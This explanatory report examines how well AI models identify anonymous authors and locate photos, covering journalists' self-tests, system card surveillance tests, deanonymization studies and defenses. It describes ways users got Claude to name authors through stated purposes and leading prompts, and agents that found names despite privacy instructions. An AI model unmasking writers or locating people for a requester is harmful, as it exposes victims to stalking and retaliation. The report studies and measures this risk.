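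One of Piper's readers raised a more serious objection. Piper has run this test on AI models for years, and if accounts of it were in Claude's training data, the model may have learned that she is a good guess whenever someone asks it to name an author. A model that answered "Kelsey Piper" for every thoughtful essay would get all five of her texts right without recognizing her style. To rule this out, a tester would need to give Claude similar essays by other people and count how often it named her. Piper's article includes only a few such trials, with writing by her friends.

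Those trials mostly support Piper's claim that people with little public writing are safe for now. Claude failed to identify friends who had published little under their real names. But when she gave it a close friend's messages from a Discord channel, it guessed two other members of the channel, including Piper herself. When given more passages, it named other mutual friends. Piper thinks people pick up habits of style from their social circle. The reader thought it more likely that Claude had started from Piper and worked outwards to her friends. Under either explanation, Claude could lead an angry employer to suspect the wrong person within the right group of friends.

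Claude's explanations did not help in checking its answers. One was that effective altruists (members of a movement Piper has written about) famously love the film she had reviewed, but Piper doubts that they do. ChatGPT's explanation was that her teenage essay was clearly by someone who would grow up to explain complex policy. Piper suspects that the models make up these explanations after choosing a name, in which case a plausible explanation is no reason to trust the name.

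### Attempts to repeat the result

Other writers soon tested whether Claude could identify them from their writing. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Claude identified Semafor's Tom Chivers from a passage in his 2019 book. This is weak evidence, because the book may well have been in Claude's training data. Semafor also reports that Claude identified Piper from 150-word snippets each time, whereas she wrote that it needed about 500 words of the novel.

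Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who gave Claude shorter and shorter passages of her unpublished work to find how little text it needed to identify her. Claude needed 1,441 words of one piece and 1,132 words of the first chapter of a science fiction novel, but only 124 words of the eulogy for her mother, even though she had removed some of the most specific biographical details. The 124-word figure is the best result from several passages, so it is weak evidence of what Claude can do with a typical paragraph.

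The most carefully described attempt, in *Claude knows who you are*, is by Stevens (2026), a much less famous writer who calls himself one of the most minor internet personalities. He cleared his custom instructions, changed his account name to "Unknown Visitor", opened an incognito chat and pasted in two paragraphs about a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move, which he had written on April 17. He had hardly ever mentioned the sport online, so the subject should not have revealed who he was. His prompt told Claude not to search the web and said that another Claude had already identified him. Claude did not name him when given the prompt without the two paragraphs.

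Stevens first reported that this worked reliably. A day later he added a correction to the LessWrong version, also titled *Claude knows who you are*. His success rate had fallen from at least 90 percent to about 15 percent under what he believed were the same conditions, and he couldn't explain why. Someone who tried the prompt on only one of those days could have called the ability reliable or dismissed it, depending on the day.

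Commenters on that post reported both successes and failures. One gave Claude Stevens's exact text, and it guessed Duncan Sabien, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Sarah Constantin, who all write for much the same online community as Stevens, the "rationalists" around LessWrong. When told that the author was British, Claude named Stevens at once. It may have identified the community from the writing, so that the nationality was enough to single out Stevens, since few well-known rationalists are British.

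A commenter in India found that Claude could see their approximate location, Bengaluru, even in incognito mode. A British location would have been a large clue to Stevens's identity. However, he sometimes succeeded while connected through other countries and with web search turned off, so location can't explain all of his successes. Piper's test through the API is a better control because the website doesn't add details such as location to API requests.

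Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer, similarly changed his mind in the comments. Claude had named Sotala when asked only to guess the native language of the author of three paragraphs. But its other guesses for Sotala's posts were nearly all rationalists too, often with quite different styles. Another Finnish rationalist reported that Claude kept attributing his writing to Sotala. Claude may have guessed Sotala simply because it could tell that the author was Finnish and a rationalist.

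Predicting who else is at risk depends heavily on whether Claude used style, subject or nationality, though the difference hardly matters to an anonymous writer in a small community. An accountant who complains online about a bad manager is one of millions, few of whom have published anything, so the method that found Stevens might not work.

### Surveillance tests in the Opus 4.7 card

Anthropic's release announcement for Claude Opus 4.7 describes improvements in coding, vision and memory, but not in author identification. The closest tests in the safeguards and agent chapters of the *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) are about surveillance, and they measure whether the model refuses.

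In long conversations about tracking and surveillance, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 91 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for Opus 4.6. Anthropic tested nine other subjects the same way, including romance scams and influence operations, none of which was identifying authors. It also gave the model control of a computer and asked it to carry out 112 harmful tasks, some involving surveillance or collecting data without permission. The model refused in 89.29 percent of attempts. When someone asked for a hidden GPS tracker without giving a reason, Opus 4.7 declined, discussed possible legitimate reasons and offered resources for stalking victims.

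Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reviews the same two chapters and doesn't mention a test of author identification. His follow-up on the model's abilities, *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, gives "fast reliable author identification" as an example of what earlier models had failed to do. "Reliable" seems too strong given Stevens's second day, but the description shows how quickly users came to treat the ability as a normal feature.

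One finding in the card helps explain why people could get Claude to name authors. Anthropic examined about 700 exchanges about ambiguous requests, found that Opus 4.7 accepted users' stated purposes more readily than Opus 4.6 did, and warned that people could exploit this. Many of the author tests depended on a stated purpose. Piper needed a "slightly heftier prompt" before Claude would identify a college applicant. A LessWrong commenter told Claude that the text was his own, so naming its author wouldn't violate anyone's privacy. Someone trying to unmask another person could make the same claim. Claude called his argument fair and correctly named Thane Ruthenis as a possible author, though it thought someone else was more likely.

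The card also gives results for Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns. In a campaign to discourage voting, the version with reduced safety training met 57.1 percent of the criteria for success, while the fully trained model scored close to zero because it usually refused to start. For the surveillance tests, the card gives results only for the fully trained model.

Anthropic had also seen hints of a related ability. Stevens recalled that the Opus 4.6 system card describes the model recognizing someone as a native Russian speaker from six rather bland English words. That anecdote could have prompted a test of what else the model can infer from a few sentences.

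Piper's discovery has not visibly changed the tests that Anthropic highlights. The October 2026 edition of its Transparency Hub, which summarizes its system cards, still covers surveillance by reporting how often a model refuses 112 computer tasks (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6 percent of them. The full cards contain more tests than these summaries.

### Who reports a success

A commenter on Stevens's post suggested that all these stories could be true and still mislead. Suppose a thousand people try the test in a week and Claude identifies ten of them. If those ten post that anonymity is over and the other 990 say nothing, readers will see ten impressive successes from a method that fails 99 percent of the time. The commenter wanted someone to test at least dozens of writers and report every result.

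This is a good reason to distrust the number of successes, but it doesn't account for all of them. Piper reported results for five of her own texts, and random guessing would be very unlikely to get all five right. Stevens argued that even a 10 percent success rate would support his claim, because his text was so short and so far from his usual subjects. The significance of that rate depends on the number of plausible candidates. Random guessing would be right 5 percent of the time if Claude had already narrowed the author down to 20 British rationalists, but almost never if the author could be anyone who writes in English.

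The people who ran these tests were also unusually easy for a model to identify. Piper says she has spent her entire adult life "obsessively writing on the internet". Journalists and bloggers have the most public writing for a model to learn from, and they have an audience for the result. Based on Claude's mistakes, mtlynch, a user of the forum Hacker News, thought it relied heavily on topic and favored very prolific writers.

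None of this gives an error rate for the most important case, where someone pastes in a stranger's text and doesn't know who wrote it. Piper knew who had written her samples, so she could tell that Claude was right about her and wrong about her friends, but an employer with an anonymous review would see only a name and a confident explanation. Suppose Claude correctly names nine out of ten prolific bloggers but gives a wrong name for nearly everyone else. Bloggers testing themselves would find it usually right, while an employer checking ordinary employees' reviews would mostly accuse the wrong people. Piper predicts that within a year or two companies will be able to identify who wrote a detailed review. This is plausible, but her experiments don't measure how close the models are to doing this.

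The bias can also hide problems. If an employer used Claude to correctly identify an employee, the employee might never learn how, and the employer would have little reason to say. The public stories are about people who chose to test themselves, so they are a poor guide to how often anyone has used these abilities against others.

### Looking for evidence of harm

Piper, McArdle and Stevens ran their tests on their own or friends' writing, and PetaPixel used its staff's photos. The results show that misuse is possible, but none of them reported a case in which a stalker or an employer found a victim this way. The developer can look for such cases more easily because it can examine conversations across many accounts. A report on the accounts it has banned could show that people were already using a model for surveillance or doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them to harassment),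 even if the system card had no test for it.

Such a report can include only the abuse that the company notices. In the o3 card, OpenAI describes a test of one of its monitors. Testers had spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous biological information and had flagged 309 unsafe conversations. In a simulation, the monitor missed four of them. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't cover attackers who change their approach after being blocked. Its statement to TechCrunch about monitoring for privacy abuse included no such figure.

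Privacy abuse is probably also harder to spot, because a stalker's question about a photo can look the same as a tourist's. If an abuse report listed no cases of people using photos to find someone, there may have been none, or the monitor may have misclassified them as ordinary questions. To know which, readers would need to know what the company searched for and how many known examples its monitor caught.

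## Experiments that measure identification of authors, locations and personal traits

Journalists and bloggers who test models on their own writing or photos can report a success and leave out a failure. In a controlled experiment, researchers collect many texts or photos whose authors or locations they already know, run a model on all of them and count every answer. They usually report precision, the share of named matches that are right, and recall, the share of all targets that the model names correctly. If a model names 50 of 100 anonymous writers and 45 of the names are right, its precision is 90 percent and its recall is 45 percent. A model with low precision could lead to people being wrongly accused, while high recall is dangerous for anyone who needs to stay anonymous.

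### Personal traits

The first large measurement was *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which gave language models posts from Reddit and had them infer traits such as the writer's location, occupation and income. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models did this with high accuracy. A skilled investigator would have noticed the same clues, so the main change was that the work became much cheaper. The title *Beyond Memorization* refers to the older worry that a model might memorize personal data and repeat it.

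Other researchers can't rerun the experiment because Staab and colleagues kept the Reddit data private to protect the people in it. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) uses new Reddit posts, collected by the same method and labeled by hand for the writers' traits. Hand labeling creates a selection bias because annotators can only label traits that show in the posts. The test therefore measures how often a model agrees with a careful reader, and it probably excludes people whose posts reveal nothing about them.

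A few traits together can be enough to find a person's name. Latanya Sweeney, a privacy researcher, showed in 2000 that ZIP code, gender and date of birth single out about 87 percent of people in the United States. The later experiments measure how often a model can identify a person by name.

### From a profile to a name

To check whether a model has named the right person, researchers need to know who the person is, and unmasking people who want to stay anonymous could hurt them. Lermen and colleagues therefore studied 338 users of the programmers' forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers had a model summarize each user's posts and remove names, account handles and personal web addresses. ETH Zurich's ethics board approved the study, and the researchers did not publish the agent or its exact prompts.

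An agent that could search the web received each summary. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and named nobody for nearly all the rest. Its recall was 67 percent at 90 percent precision, and the cost was $1 to $4 per person. The table also includes three smaller groups from the same study.

| Group | People | Correctly named | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users with a LinkedIn link | 338 | 226 (67%) | 90% |
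| Reddit users in academic communities | 25 | 13 (52%) | 72% |
| Reddit users seeking career advice | 36 | 9 (25%) | 90% |
| Scientists interviewed by Anthropic about AI | 33 | 9 (27%) | 82% |

The scientists are the most realistic group, because Anthropic had redacted their interviews before publishing them. They are also the hardest to score, because nobody outside Anthropic has an answer key. The researchers had to check the agent's 11 names by hand, and they rejected two. They had also selected only the 33 of 125 scientists in the dataset who talked about their past research, so the nine correct names are 7 percent of the full dataset.

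The other three groups have a different bias. Someone who puts a LinkedIn link in a forum profile is not trying to stay anonymous and probably mentions employers and projects more freely than a whistleblower would. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall may be too high for this reason.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) used invented interviews to test identification on a larger set of people whose names were known. They collected facts about 822 people who had identified themselves in a Reddit question-and-answer forum, using web pages those people had linked to, and had a model write an interview with each person based on the facts. They then removed names and other direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. With web search, the five best of 15 model configurations named the right person 47 to 48 percent of the time. Three open-weight models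 could name 15 to 28 percent without search.

Those rates are probably far too high for ordinary interviews, because the invented interviews contain facts from public web pages, which a search engine can find. When Wen and Li looked for matches to 1,250 real interviews from Anthropic's dataset, they could verify only 43, or 3.4 percent. There may have been other matches that they couldn't verify, but the difference from the rates for invented interviews is large.

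Lermen and colleagues also studied an attacker who already has a collection of accounts to search. A model summarizes each account, a search picks out the summaries most like the target's, and stronger models compare the best candidates and rate their confidence in the match. The attacker keeps only the most confident matches. The researchers used this method to look for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. It found 45.1 percent of them at 99 percent precision, while an older statistical method adapted from an attack on Netflix data found 0.1 percent.

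The 45.1 percent figure is uncertain, because the researchers' analysis of how pool size affects the results gives 33.0 percent for the full 89,000 accounts at the same precision. One possible reason for the difference is that the result depends on very few errors. Finding 45.1 percent of 987 people means about 445 correct matches, and 99 percent precision allows only four or five wrong ones. A couple of extra mistakes among the most confident matches could change the cutoff substantially. At 90 percent precision, the two analyses are much closer, at 54.2 and 55.2 percent.

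Results varied even more with the kind of text. The researchers split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part, about a year apart, and tried to match the two. They matched 38.4 percent of users at 99 percent precision in a pool of 10,000. When they used only film opinions from different Reddit communities, they matched 2.8 percent. At 90 percent precision, they matched 48.1 percent of people who had discussed at least ten of the same films in both places, but only 3.1 percent of people who shared one film. Splitting one account avoids the bias towards people who publish their LinkedIn pages, but it probably still makes matching too easy, because someone with a secret second account may avoid the subjects and habits of the first.

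*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the Netflix attack. Each model received a few of a person's film ratings, with some errors added, and had to pick out that person's rating history from 1,000 anonymous ones. With two ratings, GPT-5 was right 79.2 percent of the time and Claude 4.5 53.3 percent, compared with 56 to 60 percent for the older, specialized method. With eight ratings, all three were right at least 97 percent of the time. Experts had to design the older method, but the language models needed only instructions in ordinary English.

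### When most targets have no match

All 1,000 rating histories in that test had an owner to find, and all 987 LinkedIn profiles had a matching Hacker News account. A real attacker usually can't count on a match existing. Most professionals don't post on Hacker News, so the correct result for them is no match.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision. Let π be the share of targets who have a match in the pool. Among those targets, let T be the share matched correctly and W the share matched to the wrong account. Among the targets who have no match, let F be the share for whom the attacker names someone anyway. Then

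precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Suppose T is 45 percent and W is 0.45 percent, which gives 99 percent precision when everyone has a match. Suppose also, for illustration, that F is 1 percent. The table shows what happens to 10,000 targets.

| Targets with a match in the pool | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (100%) | 4,500 | 45 | 99% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 450 | 95 | 83% |
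| 100 (1%) | 45 | 99 | 31% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 4 or 5 | 100 | 4% |

The method performs equally well in every row. Precision falls because there are fewer people it could correctly name, while it still produces about 100 false names for people who have no match. An attacker who had read only the 99 percent figure would wrongly trust most of the names in the last two rows.

An attacker can accept only the strongest matches, which lowers both F and recall. Lermen and colleagues report that, on the split Reddit accounts, this still gave about 9 percent recall at 90 percent precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. This result is uncertain because it would require an F of about one in a million, and the researchers tested only 5,000 targets without a match. One false name among them would have put F at one in 5,000 and precision at about 4 percent, so the result seems to depend on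 having seen no false names above the cutoff. Zero out of 5,000 is compatible with a true F of up to about six in 10,000, at which precision would be below 2 percent.

False matches are also a problem for the attack in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), which targets people who send prompts to a chatbot through a service that hides their identity. By comparing writing, an attacker could re-identify at least one conversation for 50 to 75 percent of users in one dataset and about 10 percent in another. These figures apply at a false acceptance rate of 10 percent, so an attacker who compared a target with 1,000 unrelated people could expect about 100 false matches.

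An attacker who knows the writer is in a small group has better odds of identifying them. If an anonymous complaint must have come from one of 40 employees, π is close to 100 percent. The employer would still need enough writing from each employee to compare with the complaint.

### One text and no search

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) removed nearly all of these aids in *Frontier models need only one text*. They gave a model a single text and asked it to name the author, without web access, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing, so it could use only what it had learned in training. The test was similar to those Kelsey Piper and other writers had tried with their own writing, but it covered 18,677 texts.

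Most of these were peer reviews for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Reviewers write anonymously, and the conference never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. One of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, had been a program co-chair of the conference and still had the reviews and names. He ran all the tests on this set himself, with approval from his university's ethics board, so that the other researchers never saw the reviews. The model providers received the text of each review but not the names.

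Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.4 percent of the 15,136 reviews. The figure was 48.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 37.7 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, 22.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.4 percent for the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A name counts as correct here even if it abbreviates the first name or leaves out or adds a middle name. Requiring exact matches lowers Fable's score to 50.1 percent, but the researchers found few false matches under the looser rule. Someone guessing at random from the full list of 3,342 reviewers would almost never be right.

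The table shows Fable's results on other kinds of text. The figures for journal reviews and papers exclude texts that Pangram, an AI-writing detector, labeled as AI-generated.

| Text | How it avoids memorized answers | Correctly attributed |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | Never public | 55% |
| 398 reviews given by six researchers | Authorship never public | 56% |
| Reviews in *Nature* journals | Published after training cutoff | 78% |
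| Recent language-processing papers | Published after training cutoff | 46% (any one coauthor) |
| 1,258 Reddit comments | Published after training cutoff | 31% |

A model trained on a signed copy of a text could name its author from memory. That can't explain the ICML result, because no signed copy was ever public. For public texts, the researchers guarded against memorization by collecting only writing that appeared after Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, 2026. They used the release date because developers may keep training a model after its official knowledge cutoff. Opus 5.5 still named an author of 43 percent of the papers and the username behind 17 percent of the Reddit comments. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about ten days after the researchers finished collecting, so memorization is slightly harder to rule out for its results on public texts, though its stated cutoff is June 2026.

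These precautions don't show that the models recognize style. A model might know that only a few people work on a subject and name the best known. To test this, the researchers gave Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about 34 recent papers. It named one of the authors for 12 percent of the papers when given five topic keywords, 53 percent when given the title and abstract, and 76 percent when given the full text. The topic alone was therefore a weak clue, but the title and abstract were often enough. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, likewise found that models could use titles and abstracts to narrow five expert candidates down to a few plausible authors, even without clues from style or references.

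Of the 1,559 journal reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work, which is a clue to the reviewer's identity. Fable identified the reviewer in 80 percent of those and in 17 percent of the rest. An anonymous writer can therefore lower the risk by avoiding such clues. However, the 17 percent includes many reviews that Pangram labeled as AI-written, which the models could hardly ever attribute, so the rate for the other reviews is higher.

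### Whom the models recognize

Piper thought that people with little public writing were safe for now, and Desai and colleagues found good evidence for this. In a separate request, they asked each model to rate from 0 to 3 how well it knew a name or username. Fable named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0 and 76 percent of those it rated 3. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's rating predicted success better than how much the person had posted in the past year. Fable identified 2 percent of comments by people with no recent activity in that community and 69 percent of comments by people with more than 500 posts there.

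Fame also made fiction easier to recognize. Fable recognized 4 percent of the stories by authors who had no profile on Goodreads, a site for rating books, but every story by authors with more than 10,000 ratings. Six researchers contributed their own reviews, and Opus 5.5 correctly named the reviewer for 66 percent of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior researchers and 23 percent of those by the other four.

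This explains much of the headline figure, because people who review for a leading conference have usually published papers, and Fable could also have learned from six more years of their writing. An equally capable model would probably have done worse in 2020. An old anonymous text can therefore become easier to attribute over time, which its author could not have allowed for. The Reddit sample is also biased towards people a model might know, since it includes specialist communities. Fable named the author of 79 percent of comments in a community about the programming language C++, but only 13 percent in one about anthropology.

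More reasoning helped most with people who were only slightly familiar to the models. Raising Fable's reasoning from the lowest setting to the highest increased its accuracy on slightly familiar Reddit users from 8 to 38 percent. For very familiar users, accuracy stayed at about 88 or 89 percent. Fable identified 8 percent of unfamiliar users at the highest setting and none at lower settings. A developer who ran such a test at a low reasoning setting would therefore miss many of the people at risk.

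The models' stated confidence was also a useful guide to which names were right. On the public texts, Fable reported at least 25 percent confidence for a quarter of its answers, and 87 percent of those were right. That is about 22 correct names and 3 wrong ones per 100 texts. The wrong names would probably make up a larger share for an employer checking ordinary workers' reviews, because the model would recognize few of the writers. The employer could accept only names given with at least 80 percent confidence, since just 0.3 percent of all Fable's answers were both that confident and wrong. But that rate could be different for writers the model has never come across, and the employer would need to know it before trusting any name.

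Over five runs on the same Reddit comments, Fable's accuracy stayed between 29.9 and 31.1 percent. It got 25 percent of the comments right every time and 63 percent wrong every time. Stevens's success rate collapsed within a day, but he was using a consumer app and very little text, so the drop may reflect that setup more than models in general.

An experiment with an older model suggests that this ability is recent. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built an agent on GPT-4.1 and gave it 1,000 news articles. Even with web search, its list of 20 possible authors included the right one only 1.2 percent of the time. With a prepared database of journalists and their articles, the figure rose to 78.1 percent. The texts differ from those used by Desai and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. But the older,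 weaker model relied on a prepared database of candidates, while Fable 5.2 often identified authors without one.

### Where a photo was taken

When users discovered that o3 could work out where photos were taken, PetaPixel's eight pictures were about the best test available. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 500 photos. The researchers took the photos in six parts of California with iPhones, which recorded the true locations. The photos show homes, people in public places, or both. The researchers posed for more than 100 of them to imitate what people share on social media.

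The comparison group was 268 people hired online, who could search the web but had little experience of locating photos. A guess counted as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 meters) of the true location, the limit in California's privacy law. The table shows results for a single guess, as a share of all photos.

| Guesser | Gave a usable answer | Within 564 meters | Median error when answering |
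|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99% | 6.0% | 37 km |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 19.7% | 4.6 km |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 17.4% | 4.4 km |
| o3 | 81% | 14.7% | 5.5 km |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 6.0% | 0.4 km |
| Claude Opus 4, without extended reasoning | 24% | 5.3% | 30 km |

The best models located photos precisely about three times as often as the people did. They still failed to do this for at least four photos in five, so in 2025 a stalker with one picture would usually have found the right area but not the right street. The models' rate of precise guesses was on average about 11 percentage points lower for photos of private homes than for photos of people in public.

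GPT-4o has the smallest median error in the table, but only because it rarely answered, and probably did so when the location was easy. When Luo and colleagues prompted it to reason about the picture first, it answered 74 percent of the photos it had not answered before and placed 11.6 percent of them within the limit. Many of its earlier non-answers had therefore hidden an ability, as the results of a refusal test can.

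The photos are a biased sample. Nearly all come from urban and suburban California, which is probably well represented in the models' training data. The researchers also deliberately included details such as house numbers and license plates. A smaller test with 50 Street View images covered other states.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, extended the test to the rest of the world. They collected 525 outdoor photos from six regions, leaving out famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the location. Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.7 percent of them within one kilometer and 58.5 percent within 25 kilometers. Its median error was 9 kilometers, but its average error was 521 kilometers because a few guesses were on the wrong side of a country or continent.

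GPT-5-mini's accuracy depended heavily on the method. It placed 7.6 percent of the photos within a kilometer of their true location when the researchers simply asked where they were, 11.1 percent when it could also search the web, and 17.0 percent with a more structured procedure, which cost less than 20 cents a photo. A test that used only the plain question would have measured less than half the accuracy the model could reach.

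Shop signs and other writing appeared in 69 percent of the photos that Gemini placed within a kilometer, so "ordinary" photos can still contain strong clues. The models may also have memorized some of the photos, since 479 of the 525 came from existing public datasets and only 46 were new. On the other hand, both models are small, cheap versions, and a leading model from late 2026 might do considerably better.

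### Refusals and defenses

The models in Desai and colleagues' study rarely refused to identify a text's author. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, but still on fewer than 2 percent of texts. Including answers that called the author "anonymous", Fable gave no name for 6.9 percent of texts and Opus for 6.0 percent. Only 50 of Fable's 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers mentioned privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person. Most of the others cited a lack of evidence.

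In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Fable gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the API. The difference suggests that Anthropic could make Fable refuse more often. The researchers told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing them.

A model can find a name and still refuse to give it. When Wen and Li added privacy instructions to their agents, identification accuracy fell from 75.1 to 21.6 percent on a selected set of interviews. But in 37 percent of the responses that withheld the name, the agent had found it in its searches, and 58 percent still described details that set the person apart. A user could often identify the person from there with a search engine. To tell whether an agent has found a name, a tester has to examine its searches as well as its final answer.

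Models sometimes identify people without being asked to. Ko and colleagues built artificial cases in which an anonymous record and a named one shared a few details, then asked for a harmless analysis of both. Claude 4.5 linked the person to the anonymous record in 16 of 20 cases. Twenty cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but refusal tests that start from forbidden requests would miss all of these identifications. Privacy instructions reduced the linking but also made the model worse at its legitimate task.

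Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can reliably block attacks like theirs, because each step looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking. Location requests pose a similar problem. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can read images and found that they often gave a more precise location than people would consider appropriate in sensitive situations. Changing the prompt could make them reveal more.

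Writers can protect themselves to some extent by having a model rephrase their text. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon disguise the style of each text while keeping its meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments fell from 16.8 to 10.4 percent. The drop was largest for private peer reviews, where accuracy fell from about 41 to 15 percent for both models tested. Accuracy on papers hardly fell, presumably because rephrasing doesn't disguise the research itself. Rephrasing also did little to protect well-known authors. Opus named 32 of 34 authors who were very familiar to it before the rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

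Removing names and places gives weak protection against identification. Wen and Li masked all the named people, organizations and places in a sample of interviews that at least one agent had identified, and at least one of their agents still identified 85.3 percent of the interviews. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, halving average accuracy, but few people would want to publish an interview full of false statements.

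Protecting photos involves the same choice between protection and accuracy. Luo and colleagues tried five defenses, including blurring revealing parts of a picture and adding visual noise, and none gave reliable protection without other drawbacks. Llama Guard 4, a filter meant to catch unsafe requests, consistently labeled the photos as safe. Shi and colleagues had more success by changing a few small details, such as a sign, to suggest a similar-looking place elsewhere. Gemini-3-Flash then placed only 3.8 percent of the photos within a kilometer of their true location, down from 25.7 percent. The edited photos look much like the originals, but the false details would make them useless as news or evidence.

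All these defenses have to come before publication. A model that has already learned from years of posts under someone's own name will still be able to recognize that person's next anonymous post, even if they delete the old ones.

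## What outside researchers can verify at each level of access

How much an outsider can check depends on their access, which ranges from reading a downloaded PDF to working in the company's office. Desai and colleagues measured how often Claude Fable 5.2, which any customer can use, could name an author. Their test established that the model had this ability, but it couldn't show whether Anthropic already knew about it or had run a similar test and kept the result private.

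| Access | Can confirm | Can refute | Cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | The documents report no test of an ability | A claim that conflicts with the developer's own figures | Whether the reported scores are right |
| Public access | The released product has an ability | A claim that the product lacks it or always refuses | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Downloadable weights | What the model can do once someone removes its refusals | A claim that its safeguards are hard to remove | What a company's closed models can do |
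| Model without safeguards | An ability that refusals had hidden | A claim that a low score reflects low ability | Whether better elicitation would bring out more |
| Internal records and staff | The developer ran a test it did not publish | A claim that conflicts with unpublished results | Anything outside the agreed scope |

Only the last kind of access lets an outsider confirm an unpublished test without relying on the developer's word.

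### Documents and public access

A reader of published documents can find gaps and contradictions but usually cannot check the scores, which may well be accurate. Simula found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or on large computing budgets, and others on configurations that the public API doesn't offer. OpenAI and Google have similar practices.

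Public access lets researchers run their own tests, and one clear success can refute a claim that the model never does something. But they are testing the whole product, which includes filters and standing instructions as well as the model. For example, when Fable 5.2 blocks a request about hacking or biology, an older Claude model answers instead. The Decoder reports that with the original Fable 5, Anthropic's apps notified users of such a switch, while the API blocked the request by default. A tester who ignored the notices would have recorded the weaker model's answers as Fable's.

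Other safeguards are harder to notice. Simula found that Anthropic had added one to the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 release that lowers performance on some advanced tasks with no explicit notice to the user. A tester who got a poor answer because of it might blame the model's ability. Public access can also end without warning. Anthropic shut both models down for every user after a US export control directive, and customers could not rerun anything while the models were offline.

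These problems matter less for privacy inference than for hacking, because the filters don't target privacy inference and Fable 5.2 rarely refused to name an author through the API. A test through public access should come fairly close to measuring the model's full ability, but it doesn't show what testing the developer did. If a model always declined to name authors in much the same words, the developer had probably trained it to do so, which would suggest that staff had thought about the problem. They might still never have measured how often the model identified authors correctly.

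### Weights and models without safeguards

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. A tester's copy never changes, no company can suspend the tester's account, and the tester can train the model further until it stops refusing requests. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, and METR's *Updates* lists a summary of METR's recommendations on the severe-risk experiments OpenAI ran for these models. Outsiders can now run their own experiments on the same weights.

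Results for an open model are a poor guide to closed ones. In the study by Desai and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named conference reviewers about a tenth as often as Fable 5.2 did. The lower rate still matters because it is roughly what an attacker can achieve with no company watching, and DeepSeek can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

Only the developer of a closed model can provide a copy without safeguards. Organizations can apply for Mythos, but only for cybersecurity or biomedical work, so researchers studying stalking or anonymity may not qualify.

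Removing the safeguards rules out refusal as the reason for a low score, but the testers may still have had too little time or a different version from the one released. METR had a limited period in March 2026 to test an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. For o3, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers had received both early checkpoints and final launch candidates. Access to both is better than access to early checkpoints alone, provided the testers report which version produced each result.

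### Records and staff

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports using evidence that the public can't see. For a 2025 review, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such a review can lead a company to change its documents. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to make the revisions to the public report that the updated review anticipated.

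METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and see the models' raw reasoning. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes.

A reviewer with this access could find out whether a company had ever tested for privacy inference by searching its evaluation results and asking the people who run the evaluations. One results file would prove that the test took place. Finding no file would be weaker evidence that it didn't, since the file may have an unhelpful name, the person who ran the test may have left, or the company may have withheld some records. The best available evidence that no test took place would probably be an empty search together with a written statement from the company that it had run none.

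### How to test a release that has no coverage

If a developer's documents report no test of author identification for a released model, a researcher with public access can run one. The researcher should first write down the question and what will count as a correct answer. Otherwise, they may be tempted to accept a vague answer like "someone who writes for LessWrong" after seeing it.

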